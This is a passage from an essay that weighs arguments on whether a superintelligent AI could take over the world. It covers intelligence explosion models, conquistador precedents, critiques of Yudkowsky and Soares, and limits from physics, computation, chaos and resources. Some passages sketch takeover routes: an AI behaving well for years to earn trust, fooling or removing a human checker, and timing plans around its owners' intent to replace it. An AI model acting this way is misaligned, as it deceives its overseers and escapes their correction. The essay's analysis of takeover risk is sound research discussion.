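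Benthall points out that R might rise too, because researchers usually find the easy improvements first. Suppose a system starts with an intelligence of 1, gets no outside help, and initially grows at a rate that would double its intelligence in a year if R stayed constant. With a constant R, it reaches about 1,000 after ten years. If R rises in proportion to intelligence, the system gains about 0.7 every year and reaches only about 8 after ten years.

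To find out how R behaves, Benthall looks at prediction, which every plan needs. In his model, an agent starts with a prior, which is the probability it gives each hypothesis before it sees any data, and then updates these probabilities by Bayes' theorem. It can improve its predictions in several ways, but each has a limit:

- It can calculate more accurately, but never better than perfectly.
- It can calculate faster, but only up to the speed of its hardware.
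- It can't intelligently improve its prior, because any good reason to change its beliefs would have to come from data.
- It can get better data, but for that it has to deal with the outside world.

He concludes that an agent can't get far by rewriting its own code and would mainly need more hardware and data. He rightly calls this "not a decisive argument" against an intelligence explosion, because a limit only matters to a system that is close to it, and he doesn't show how close present or future systems are. A machine that could earn money or break into computers might get the hardware and data it needed, but it would then depend on things other people own, and the owners might notice.

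Another problem, raised in *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, is that there may be no single quantity I to put into the equation. Intelligence may be a collection of separate abilities that each need their own improvements. A commenter replied that an AI could work on several abilities at once. That seems right, but progress would then depend on whichever necessary ability was hardest to improve.

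Grace's simpler objection is that a feedback loop can be slow, and that technology has long helped to improve technology without an explosion. AI systems now help with AI research too, which adds to O in the equation, but R may be rising as well.

Even a fast intelligence explosion wouldn't by itself establish any of the four readings, because it concerns how intelligent a machine becomes, not what it can do with its intelligence. Benthall provisionally accepts Bostrom's further claim that a large enough lead in intelligence brings a decisive strategic advantage. If that claim is true, speed matters a great deal, because a machine that improves eightfold in ten years may still have many rivals, while one that improves a thousandfold before its rivals improve at all would have none.

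### Conquests by small forces

An AI might not need an overwhelming advantage to get its way. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, argues that small forces have occasionally conquered large parts of the world with only a moderate advantage, though he warns that he isn't a historian.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec empire had several million people, including more than 200,000 in its capital, Tenochtitlan. Cortés took the emperor hostage and ruled through him for a time. He also defeated a larger Spanish force sent to arrest him for his illegal expedition. After a revolt drove him out of the capital with heavy losses, he allied with the city of Tlaxcala and returned. In the final assault, in 1521, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and at least 80,000 local allies.

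Francisco Pizarro reached the even larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. He too seized the emperor, after coming to meet him with promises of peace. Afonso de Albuquerque, who usually had about a thousand European soldiers, captured strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, even though some of his enemies had more cannons than he did.

The Spaniards' better weapons helped, but Kokotajlo doubts that they were enough. He asks whether 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them and gone home. He guesses that the invaders were also better at strategy and diplomacy because they had done this sort of thing before. An AI wouldn't have experience of taking over the world, but he suggests that greater intelligence might make up for that. This is a large step, since the story provides no evidence that the Spaniards were more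 intelligent than the Aztecs.

The most common reply is that disease accounted for much of the conquistadors' success. Smallpox killed huge numbers of people in Mexico, and the Incas were suffering both a plague and a civil war. Kokotajlo at first accepted part of this and added that his conclusion might hold only in times of chaos. After reading three long histories, he withdrew the qualification. Afonso's case supports his view, because neither plague nor civil war played a part in it, but Afonso wanted ports, not whole empires.

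The other reply is that the conquerors relied on local allies. In the last battle for Tenochtitlan, at most about one in a hundred of Cortés's soldiers was Spanish. Kokotajlo agrees, and he thinks this makes an AI takeover easier to imagine. There might be a war between two groups of humans, rather than between robots and humans, in which one group had AI advisers and gradually came to obey them. The Spaniards' allies won the war and then lost their independence when the Spaniards broke their treaties.

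But alliances like these are possible only when the opponents are divided, and many of the Aztecs' neighbours already hated them before Cortés arrived. The conquests are therefore weak evidence of dominance, which requires winning even against organised opposition. They are better evidence of good odds, though how good is unclear. Kokotajlo denies that he chose only the successes, and says that the conquistadors didn't have many failures. But Ferdinand Magellan, for one, was killed in April 1521, just before the final assault on Tenochtitlan, after joining a local quarrel in the Philippines with a few dozen men.

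### The case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at MIRI, use several of these arguments in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They expect any superintelligence built with anything like present methods to kill everyone, whichever group builds it. *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a critical review in The Argument, identifies three explicit and two implicit premises in the book. The first explicit premise is that a superintelligent AI could destroy humanity if it wanted to.

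Yudkowsky and Soares defend this premise in a chapter called "We'd Lose". According to Quirk's *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, they admit that they don't know how an AI would attack, but their best guess is that it would use strange technology that people hadn't realised was possible. They compare humanity to the Aztecs facing guns, and they imagine somebody teaching an ancient blacksmith to build a refrigerator. Presumably he could follow the instructions without understanding why the box should get cold. They also suggest specific technologies, which Quirk finds fantastical.

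This combines the chess argument with the argument from technology. The method is unknown, but the stronger side wins, and new technology makes it stronger. The refrigerator shows well how a device can work by principles its builder has never heard of. The Aztecs are a weaker example. Guns surprised them, but according to Kokotajlo, 500 men with guns would probably have failed without diplomacy and tens of thousands of allies.

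Yudkowsky and Soares's thesis also requires the dominance reading to be close to certain, which is a stronger claim than Bostrom's "quite possibly". If a superintelligence that attacked humanity had a one-in-three chance of winning, building one would be extremely dangerous, but it wouldn't be true that everyone dies if anyone builds it.

Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, another critical review, disputes the picture of a single AI that leaves everyone behind. According to the review, most other researchers who worry about AI takeover are much less convinced that one system will rapidly become able to defeat all of humanity. Even the supporters of *AI 2027*, a forecast that the reviewer considers relatively extreme, expect several competing AIs to become more capable and more power-seeking over years. People would then have many chances to catch them and take precautions.

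That is a strong objection to the book's certainty, but a weaker one to its fears. Several AIs could still defeat humanity together, as Karnofsky argues, and people will catch the early ones only if those AIs try something before they are strong enough to succeed. A patient AI might instead behave well for years, and people might give it more responsibility as a result.

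## What could no intelligence achieve, however great?

No one, including a superintelligence, will ever find a way to divide every angle into three equal parts with only a compass and an unmarked ruler. Pierre Wantzel proved in 1837 that no such method exists. But a carpenter who needs a third of an angle can use a protractor. Many of the limits that hold for every mind are like this one, in that an agent can often get what it wants without breaking them.

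### Logic and physics

Logic alone refutes the literal claim that a superintelligence could achieve any goal it sets. Suppose one superintelligence wants to turn all the iron on Earth into paperclips and another wants to turn all of it into staples. At least one of them will fail, and if they share the iron, both will. Even a weak opponent can sometimes block a goal. A superintelligence can't beat a careful ten-year-old at noughts and crosses, because the game always ends in a draw when neither player makes a mistake.

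Bostrom didn't mean the premise so literally. The argument about iron doesn't refute the dominance reading, which only concerns human opposition. But a superintelligence strong enough to dominate humanity could still be blocked by another of equal strength.

No intelligence could send a signal faster than light. A radio signal, which travels at that speed, takes between about 3 and 22 minutes to get from Earth to Mars, depending on where the planets are. If a superintelligence on Earth sees a Mars rover rolling towards a cliff, the picture is already minutes old, and the order to brake will take minutes more to arrive. It could put a copy of itself on the rover, but the copy would have to act alone. The limit matters much less on Earth, since light could go halfway round the planet in about 0.07 seconds.

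Computing also uses energy. The physicist Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that erasing one bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat, kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10^−21 joules. A brain runs on roughly 20 watts, which at this minimum is enough for about 7 × 10^21 erasures a second. Karnofsky assumed that a human-level system performs 10^14 operations per second, which would allow about 70 million erasures per operation. The limit therefore leaves a lot of room above humans.

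It does rule out some brute-force methods. Suppose a superintelligence wants to read a message that someone has encrypted with a 256-bit key. There are about 10^77 possible keys. If an ordinary computer erased only one bit for each key it tried, and used the entire output of the Sun at room temperature, it would need about 3 × 10^22 years to try them all. (Computers that avoid erasing information could in principle use less energy. A quantum computer would need far fewer steps, but still more than 10^38.)

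A spy would steal an encryption key rather than try to break the cipher. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the essayist Gwern lists ways in which the US National Security Agency obtains secrets without any mathematical breakthrough, according to the documents that Edward Snowden leaked. The agency intercepts computers in the post and plants bugs in them, taps the private cables between data centres, and gets keys by legal order or by breaking in. Gwern concludes that the difficulty of the underlying mathematics is often among the least important factors in a system's security.

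### Choices that an agent can't test

An agent faces two unmarked doors. One leads to everything it wants, and the other to certain death. It has no way to tell which is which, and it can't come back through a door once it has entered.

If the agent chooses the left door with probability p, its chance of surviving is p if the left door is safe and 1 − p if the right door is safe. These can't both be more than one half, so no strategy guarantees better than even odds. If the agent has to get through ten such pairs of doors in a row, the best it can guarantee is a 1 in 1,024 chance of surviving. More intelligence wouldn't help, because the agent has no evidence about which doors are safe.

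The doors are a simple version of an environment in Leike and Hutter's *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), where the agent's first action takes it either to "heaven", where it gets the full reward forever, or to "hell", where it gets none ever. Leike and Hutter use this to show how much AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest possible Legg-Hutter score, depends on its prior. AIXI must choose its first action without any evidence. Whatever it chooses, there is an environment in which that action leads to hell and every other action leads to heaven. If the measure gives this environment 99.9 per cent of the weight, AIXI scores at most 0.001, while an agent that starts with any other action scores at least 0.999. With a suitable weighting, even an agent that does nothing can have very nearly the highest score.

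An agent can also get stuck in an environment that contains no fatal trap. Leike and Hutter construct a prior on which departing from a fixed routine very probably leads to hell, a state with no further reward. AIXI then keeps to the routine as long as it expects tolerable rewards from it, so it never learns that departing is safe. For example, if the task is to predict a series of bits, with a reward for each correct guess, AIXI will stick with a routine that gets one bit in three right, although tossing a coin would do better.

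The obvious remedy is to explore more. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) also says that a bad prior can permanently keep AIXI from acting optimally, and that adding exploration eases the problem. But exploring is dangerous when some actions are fatal. Leike and Hutter discuss an agent called BayesExp, which explores so much that it takes actions it expects to greatly reduce its reward. In the long run, it does on average as well as any agent could from the same position. This guarantee is weak, because an agent in an inescapable trap may be doing as well as any agent could there.

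These results also limit the scope of Hutter's proof that AIXI eventually performs optimally where a general agent can. The proof doesn't apply to the class of all computable environments, because no single agent can eventually perform optimally in all of them.

In real life, though, there are usually some clues about what is behind a door. A superintelligence could look for worn handles, ask who built the place, or send a cheap robot through first. If it had read most of what people have written, it would rarely lack clues entirely. Leike and Hutter themselves regard the priors in their examples as unnatural.

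Some important choices are hard to test in advance. An AI planning to overpower humanity could study people's defences, except those kept secret from it. It couldn't rehearse the whole attempt in the real world, and if it failed, people might never give it another chance. Its intelligence could help it estimate the odds better, but wouldn't make success certain.

### Problems too hard to compute

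Some kinds of question have answers that no general method can always find. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that one of them is whether a computer program will eventually stop or run forever. If a checker could always answer this correctly, someone could write a program that runs the checker on itself and then does the opposite of its answer. The checker would be wrong about that program, so no perfect checker can exist.

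A superintelligence that runs on a computer is also a program, so the proof applies to it. For similar reasons, it couldn't have a method that tells, for every possible program, whether the program will ever take some forbidden action. This limit might matter if it wanted to build a successor with the same goals. But it wouldn't need a method that works for every program, because it could choose a design simple enough to prove things about.

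Other problems are solvable in principle but seem to take far too long. A salesman who wants the shortest round trip through 20 cities has about 6 × 10^16 routes to choose from, and about 10^46 with 40 cities. Some methods are much better than checking every route, but no known method is fast in every case, and most computer scientists think none exists. They call problems of this kind NP-hard.

The writer Ramez Naam, whom *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes at length, argues that machines won't rapidly become godlike because some problems get steeply harder as they get larger. A much more powerful mind can handle only slightly larger versions of them. Nathan Myhrvold similarly expects hard mathematical problems to always leave work for people.

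Gwern answers that these results are mostly about finding exact answers in the worst case, and that real goals rarely require this. By 2007 researchers had found a round trip through 1,904,711 places around the world that was at most 0.0474 per cent longer than the shortest possible one, which would be more than good enough for a delivery company. An agent can also change the problem. For example, a warehouse robot that navigates less well than a human worker can follow barcodes placed on the floor.

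An agent can win a contest without finding perfect answers. Chess and Go are hard in the way Myhrvold describes, yet programs beat every human at both because they only have to make fewer mistakes than their opponents. Small advantages can also add up. Gwern uses chess ratings to estimate that Komodo, a leading program of 2016, would have a 94 per cent chance of winning each game against Magnus Carlsen at his peak, and so about a 99.8 per cent chance of winning a five-game match.

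Gwern goes too far if he means that complexity is no guide to what is difficult. A commenter on *Complexity no bar to AI*, a discussion of the essay on the forum LessWrong, calls complexity "a decent heuristic", especially for the average difficulty of finding an approximate answer. For example, sorting a list is easy and simulating quantum mechanics is hard, as complexity theory predicts.

Protein structure is a good test because Naam used protein folding as one of his examples. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. If each link in a chain of 100 could take only three positions, the chain would have about 5 × 10^47 possible shapes. Computer scientists have proved that finding the best fold is NP-hard even in simplified models. But in 2020 AlphaFold 2, from the AI company DeepMind, was tested blind on proteins whose structures laboratories had worked out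 but not yet published. Its median score was about 92 out of 100, and scientists regard about 90 as comparable to laboratory results.

AlphaFold 2 didn't solve the general problem of protein folding. It learned from about 170,000 known structures, and it does less well on proteins that have no fixed shape. Natural proteins are easier than the worst case. Most fold in seconds or less, since a protein that folded too slowly would be useless to a living thing.

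This is good evidence against using worst-case results to predict that AI will fail at science. It is weaker evidence about conflict, because opponents can deliberately choose hard problems. Cipher designers, for example, look for problems that are hard in nearly every case, whereas there was selection pressure for proteins to fold easily.

### Chaos and the forecast horizon

In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace wrote that nothing would be uncertain to an intellect that knew the position of every particle and every force acting on it. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, reply that nobody's knowledge is perfect, and that in a chaotic system a small error soon becomes a large one. Their post introduces an investigation of chaos by the research group AI Impacts.

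In simple chaos, errors grow exponentially, and a formula gives the forecast horizon:

T = (1/λ) × ln(Δ/δ)

- T is how far ahead a forecast is still useful.
- δ is the error in the first measurement.
- Δ is the largest error that still leaves the forecast useful.
- λ, the Lyapunov exponent, is the rate at which errors grow.

If errors double every two days, λ is (ln 2)/2, or about 0.35 per day. A measurement a thousand times better then extends the forecast by ln(1,000)/0.35, or about 20 days, because a thousand is about ten doublings and each takes two days. Another 20 days would need another thousandfold improvement. Adding a whole year would need a measurement about 10^55 times better.

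Errors grow even faster in pinball. Heninger (2023) calculates in *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball* that uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits one of the round disks on the table. After 12 bounces, an error that started the size of an atom has grown as large as the disks. Better instruments can't fix this for long, because quantum mechanics prevents anyone from knowing both the ball's position and its speed exactly.

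Some features of chaotic systems are predictable. Nobody can say whether it will rain in Paris on a given day next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January. A superintelligence might find such patterns that people have missed. But Heninger and Johnson warn that in some chaotic systems even the averages change unpredictably.

The weather seems to be harder to predict than the formula suggests. Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, explains an argument that the meteorologist Edward Lorenz made in 1969. Errors in small features, such as clouds, grow faster than errors in large storms, and then spread to the storms. Suppose that a model gives useful forecasts for 7 days, and that each time its grid becomes twice as fine, it gains only half as much time as it did the time before. Even with an infinitely fine grid, the horizon is 7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …)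 = 14 days. (Nobody has proved that the equations of fluid motion really have this property.)

In *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig (2026) tested this with ICON, a conventional physics-based model. They reduced the errors in its starting conditions step by step to a thousandth of today's level. Down to about a tenth, each reduction extended the forecast horizon at the steady rate the formula predicts. Further reductions added less, and the horizon levelled off at 12 to 13 days.

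### What AI weather models have changed

AI weather models now beat the best conventional ones on many measures of forecast accuracy, and they need far less computing to make each forecast. They learn from about 40 years of past weather, without anyone programming the physics into them. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an earlier estimate that forecasting from data alone would take about 10^30 years of records. That estimate assumed forecasters would search the records for weather closely resembling today's. People should be cautious about claims that something is impossible, because a limit on one method may not apply to another.

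In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) challenge the two-week horizon. For 732 starting times in 2020, they adjusted the starting conditions of GraphCast, an AI weather model, until its forecasts matched what had happened. The adjustments reduced the error at ten days by 86 per cent on average. A smaller set of forecasts, run with more precise arithmetic, kept some skill beyond 30 days.

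But Vonich and Hakim could find these starting conditions only because they already knew the later weather. When they put the same conditions into a different AI model, the improvement was at most about 21 per cent, so part of the adjustment was probably compensating for GraphCast's mistakes. They say it is still unknown whether anyone could find such conditions in real time.

AI forecasting models may also be poor evidence on this subject. Selz and Craig found that none of the six they tested reproduced the butterfly effect in a physically consistent way. Some behaved as if better measurements could extend forecasts forever. Others showed a limit, but it came from numerical noise, and in two models that noise disappeared when they ran on a different kind of processor.

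Hassanzadeh and colleagues think the accuracy and the missing butterfly effect have the same cause. The training data leave out small, fast features of the weather, so a model learns their average effect on large weather systems without learning how quickly errors in those features grow. In a test of Pangu-Weather, another AI model, the version that moves ahead 24 hours at a time gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days. The version that moves ahead one hour at a time showed error growth more like the butterfly effect, but its forecasts were useful for only 2 days.

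AI has improved weather forecasts within the two-week horizon and reduced the computing power they need. It has also raised some doubt about exactly where that horizon is, but nobody has yet shown that they can reliably forecast the daily weather a month ahead.

### Steering without predicting

Readers of Heninger and Johnson's post replied that an agent can often steer a system that it can't predict. People build roofs without knowing when it will rain, and farmers store grain without knowing which harvest will fail. A good pinball player tries to keep the ball where the flippers can control it. A commenter on *You can’t predict a game of pinball*, the LessWrong version of Heninger's post, objected that he had shown only that a table without a player is unpredictable, which leaves open how well a player could do.

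Suppose a balloon starts 1 km off course and its error doubles every two days. If nobody steers it, it will be about 1,000 km off course after 20 days. If a navigator brings it back to within 1 km every two days, it will never be more than 2 km off, even though she can't predict next week's wind. Chaos can also make steering easier, since a tiny push in the right place may have a large effect later.

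*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* gives the example of a double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from the end of another. It normally swings chaotically, but rapid vibration can hold it upright. The post also objects that the argument from chaos would show that humans can't carry out plans either. A sceptic would have to show that humans have already found nearly all the regularities useful for planning. According to the post, there is no good reason to assume this, and the history of science suggests it is false.

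These replies show that it is possible to control something without being able to predict it. But steering requires continued access. If the navigator loses radio contact for 20 days, she is no better off than if she had never steered. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) applies the same idea to people. Someone might control a person whose behaviour is unpredictable, but would have to intervene faster than prediction errors grow. An AI would therefore need to keep talking to someone to keep them under its influence.

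Even when a principle is clear, the access needed to apply it can be hard to get. Around 1950 the mathematician John von Neumann suggested that people would predict the stable processes in the weather and control the unstable ones, but more than 70 years later nobody can reliably steer a hurricane.

An AI's opponents can also steer events, sometimes without much intelligence. A thermostat keeps a room warm in changing weather without any information about the weather itself. If an AI pushes a company towards a bad decision, an accountant of modest intelligence who checks the books every week may push it back. To prevent this, the AI would have to fool or remove the accountant, or make changes faster than he can undo them.

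People can also make themselves unpredictable on purpose. In rock-paper-scissors, someone who chooses by rolling a die will on average win a third of the rounds, lose a third and draw a third, whoever the opponent is. A superintelligence could do no better against them than a child could, unless it could see or influence the die. This defence works in some games but not in others, such as chess, where someone who plays random moves will lose very quickly.

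### What is left of the four readings

The literal reading is false for several independent reasons. The usefulness reading is stronger, because better instruments, more computers and longer access all let an agent do more within the limits. The agent still gains from these improvements, though the returns may shrink, as they do when each extra 20 days of forecast requires another thousandfold improvement.

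These limits don't refute the good-odds reading either, because it doesn't require certainty. Even an AI choosing between two unmarked doors has a one-in-two chance of picking the right one. Hidden dangers can lower the odds of a takeover, but nothing in logic or physics requires those odds to be low.

The dominance reading needs a small correction, because "almost any physically possible outcome" has to exclude outcomes that depend on information or computation nobody can obtain. Suppose someone encrypts a message with a random 256-bit key and burns the only copies of the key and the original text. A machine could print the original text by luck, so that outcome is physically possible, but it probably couldn't do so on purpose.

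With that correction, the dominance claim might still be true. The paperclip machine doesn't need to solve every NP-hard problem or predict next year's weather to beat its human opponents, who usually reach such limits sooner. But where humans already perform close to the limit, as in noughts and crosses or month-ahead weather forecasts, extra intelligence helps little, and the side with more soldiers, servers or allies may win.

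## Can greater intelligence overcome a lack of resources, time and allies?

In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel (2026) argues that a clever person may have very little power, even where cleverness makes a whole society strong. His example is Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine but died in poverty and lies in an unmarked grave, while Britain, which had many engineers like him, built a global empire.

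Patel once told someone that intelligence is the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains, which is close to Legg and Hutter's definition. The other person asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel admits that by this standard Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived, and concludes that he had defined intelligence as power. If intelligence instead means skill with abstract concepts, the most powerful people clearly aren't the most intelligent. Trump is powerful because his government gives him authority and hundreds of millions of people regard that government as legitimate.

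This is a little unfair to Legg and Hutter, whose measure averages performance over a huge number of environments. Stalin did extremely well in one, and nobody knows how he would have done as a penniless immigrant in Brazil. But however we define intelligence, authority, money, allies and time all help people get what they want, and a superintelligence might begin with none of them.

A reader of Patel's post asked in reply whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. Intelligence can be a strong input to power even if the most powerful people are well short of the most intelligent, just as height helps a great deal in basketball even though the best player isn't the tallest person in the world. The achievement premise depends on how far a given advantage in intelligence can replace other inputs, such as resources, time and allies.

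### Ability and success among people

Some evidence comes from the Swedish army, which tested the reasoning of the men it enlisted. Ernesto Dal Bó and colleagues used the scores to compare men in elite occupations. *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), by the computer scientists Barak and Edelman, reproduces some of the results.

| Occupation | Average score (standard deviations above the mean) | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
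|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 1.2 | 640 |
| Economists | 1.0 | 530 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 | 568 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 | 802 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Mayors | 0.6 | 679 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 0.4 | 675 |

Doctors have the highest scores here, but the heads of large companies earn three times as much. Barak and Edelman argue that if fast, accurate processing of information were the key to running a company or a country, leaders would come from the top 0.1 per cent of scores. The average head of a large company scores higher than only about 80 per cent of men. Barak and Edelman find it hard to believe that companies are overlooking better candidates, given how much they pay their chief executives.

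The table is weaker evidence for their conclusion than it seems. Among chief executives, both scores and earnings rise with the size of the company, as you would expect if intelligence helped people to lead. The army also marked its tests on a nine-point scale whose top mark is only two standard deviations above the mean, so no group could have averaged three. And occupations differ in more than difficulty. A brilliant person who would rather treat patients than run a company raises the doctors' average, but that higher average doesn't show who would run the company better.

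American figures point the same way as the Swedish ones. Grace cites estimates that people with an IQ of 130, which is higher than about 98 per cent of the population, earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. She adds that elected politicians are only slightly cleverer than the people they represent, and that Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, "isn't a major force in the world". She also notices that many people who get rich through cleverness do so by displaying it, as writers and comedians do. Scientists and engineers, who use theirs to make decisions about the world, less often become very rich. (She allows that this may only reflect which fields give the winner nearly everything.)

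Extending these trends to a superintelligence would be a mistake. Grace's figures imply $3,000 to $9,000 a year for each standard deviation of IQ. If that trend held, someone fifty standard deviations above average would earn at most about $450,000 a year more than an average person. That estimate isn't credible, because the trend comes from people who each have one body, sleep at night, and compete for the same jobs with others much like themselves. The data include no mind that can do a thousand jobs at once or solve a problem that no human can.

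Some people go further and say that human minds are nearly identical, so comparisons between them reveal little about the value of intelligence. Grace doubts this. In chess, about 2,000 rating points separate the best human players from the worst. By her rough figures, the gap between an amateur and someone who moves at random is between 400 and 2,800 points. Programs also took about four decades to get from amateur play, in the 1950s, to beating the world champion in 1997. So the human range isn't a tiny part of the scale, at least in chess. This is a fair answer to the claim, but it compares the human range with what is below it, and a superintelligence would be above it.

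The difference between individuals and groups may matter more. Patel, following the economist Garett Jones, says that a person's IQ is only modestly correlated with income, while a country's average IQ is strongly correlated with how well the country does. He attributes this to spillovers, saying that people in smarter societies save more, cooperate better and can build things like semiconductors together. The national correlation is hard to interpret, because rich countries also have better schools and food, which raise test scores. But if Patel's explanation is even partly right, individual earnings understate the effect of intelligence, because most of the benefit goes to other people.

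Patel expects automated firms to outcompete everyone in ordinary capitalist ways, and doesn't expect a single AI to outthink the world. One reader objected that an AI is already a collective, because it can copy itself and share memories, and that AIs will communicate with each other far more easily than with people. Trevithick couldn't make ten thousand copies of himself to work for him. If AIs can do that, it's wrong to compare them with one badly paid genius, though the copies would still need computers and somebody's permission to use them.

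### How much better than humans is it possible to be?

Greater intelligence can make up for fewer resources only if there is room to be much better than people at the things that matter, which Grace calls headroom. Noughts and crosses has no headroom, and fork design has little, because most of a fork's value comes from having a handle with prongs on the end. Grace guesses that many other tasks have plenty, but says this isn't obvious.

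Chess had a lot. Players have Elo ratings, which turn into expected results by a simple formula:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

D is the difference between the two players' ratings, and E is the higher-rated player's expected score per game, with a draw counting as half a point. Stafford reports in *Superhuman intelligence already exists* that the highest human rating ever is Magnus Carlsen's 2882, while the best programs are above 3600. A gap of 718 points gives an expected score of about 0.98, though the comparison is rough because programs earn their ratings mainly against other programs. Programs gained this lead even though people had studied chess for centuries.

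But these ratings come from games in which both sides start with the same pieces, and the dominance reading is about what happens when resources are unequal. In chess, skill can't make up for every handicap. A program with only its king left can't win, whatever its rating, because a lone king can't give checkmate. A program missing one pawn presumably still beats nearly everyone. Somewhere between the two, the handicap becomes too large, and that point depends partly on how long each side has to think, since a hurried human makes more mistakes. We can't work out that point from the rating gap, and it might be quite different for a war or an election.

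Competitive tasks usually leave more room for improvement than forks do. Grace explains that when success means beating an opponent, extra skill stays valuable as long as the opponent keeps improving too. But if both sides improve, neither may gain anything. She imagines incredible virtual prosecutors facing incredible virtual defence lawyers, with the verdicts unchanged. Whether AI skill would upset the balance between AIs and humans therefore depends on who else has that skill.

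The AI researcher François Chollet has argued that intelligence has limited headroom. In posts that Noahpinion quotes, he describes it as a "conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". He compares making a mind more intelligent to making a ball rounder rather than building a tower higher, because at some point the ball is already very round. He grants that individual humans aren't quite there yet. The comparison is helpful, but Chollet assumes that humans are already near the limit, which is what he needs to show. A mind close to perfect at drawing conclusions from evidence might also be thousands of times faster than a person, remember everything it has read, and run on many machines. These advantages would certainly help it in a contest, even though they aren't improvements in intelligence as Chollet defines it.

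In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say they don't expect AI to outperform trained people by a meaningful margin at forecasting geopolitical events, such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The trained people in this comparison may work in teams and use simple automated tools.

Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, objected that evolution on the African savannah didn't select for accurate forecasts, so there is no reason to think humans have reached the limit of forecasting accuracy. A later guide to the essay in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology replies that this limit isn't biological. A savannah-dweller couldn't predict an election, but modern forecasters have polls, training and computers. Narayanan and Kapoor think teams of such forecasters come close to the irreducible error,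 which remains however well someone uses the available data. For a fair die, the best forecast is one in six for each number, and a cleverer forecaster can't improve on it. They accept that better data or training would reduce the error in forecasting elections, but human teams could use those too.

This reply to Alexander makes the right comparison, because organised opponents of a superintelligence would be teams with tools. But the two predictions may be wrong, and experiments can directly test the one about persuasion. They are also narrower than the dominance reading. An AI that forecasts elections no better than a good team might be much better at breaking into computers or designing machines, and Narayanan and Kapoor don't say that every task leaves as little room to improve on human performance as forecasting does.

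Barak and Edelman are also sceptical about persuasion. They point out that anyone who has tried to talk a dog out of a bone, or a child out of a toy, knows how little an advantage in intelligence can help. A good dog trainer would offer the dog some chicken. This would work partly because the trainer understands what the dog wants and partly because the trainer has chicken, so the example supports the general objection about resources better than it supports their doubts about persuasion.

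### Work that can't be hurried

Some delays don't depend on intelligence. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei is optimistic about what AI could do for the world, but he doesn't expect it to do everything at once. Borrowing an idea from economics, he writes that an air force needs both planes and pilots, and that hiring more pilots doesn't help much when it has run out of planes (passage reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario*, 2024). He suggests asking, in the same way, how much a given task would benefit from more intelligence and what else would run out first.

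*Marginal Returns to Intelligence*, an online simulator based on the essay, lists five things that Amodei thinks could limit what greater intelligence can achieve. Real-world experiments take time. Some problems need data that nobody has collected. Some systems are too complex to predict. People may resist, or the law may require them to take part. Finally, the laws of physics make some things impossible.

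A simple calculation shows how much a slow step can matter. Suppose developing a medicine takes ten years, four of them spent on thinking and six on trials with patients. If f is the fraction of the time that goes on thinking, and an AI does the thinking s times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If a project takes ten years and an AI can do four years' worth of the work, an AI that thinks 100 times faster finishes its part in about two weeks. The other six years of work still remain, so the project takes just over six years and is only about 1.7 times as fast. Making the AI a million times faster would save at most another two weeks. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law.

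But the six years of trials could be shortened too. A cleverer researcher might find a blood test that shows within months whether the medicine works, or choose patients who respond sooner. If the trials then took one year, the project would be nearly ten times as fast. Amodei likewise expects other factors to limit intelligence severely at first, but he thinks greater intelligence will increasingly make it possible to get around them, except for physical laws.

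A commenter on *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a LessWrong discussion of Amodei's essay, thinks Amodei is still too confident about the limits. For most of the bottlenecks, the commenter doesn't see how anyone could be sure that they can't be sped up or avoided, given many times more intellectual labour than our whole civilisation has spent on any topic. That's a reasonable reply to someone who says that no shortcut exists, but it gives little reason to believe that one exists in a particular case, since people can also spend a lot of intellectual labour on a problem and find that it really does take six years.

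The same disagreement arises over how quickly AI could improve itself. Amodei thinks that powerful AI will probably help to create even more powerful AI, but that the effect will be smaller than people imagine because intelligence has diminishing returns. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect self-improvement to lead to superintelligence at all, because they think the obstacles to building and deploying powerful systems are outside the systems, where a better design can't remove them. By contrast, *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* considers it plausible that AI systems could become major or even dominant actors within days or weeks.

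An AI that wanted power would face slow steps too, since it would have to build things, move them and wait for people to make decisions. But unlike the medical researchers, who have to cure the disease that people have, it could look through many possible plans and pick one with few slow steps. Slowness would also hurt it only if it had a deadline. If its owners were about to replace it, a plan that takes ten weeks might be too slow, but an AI that nobody suspected could follow a plan that takes ten years.

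### Planning years ahead

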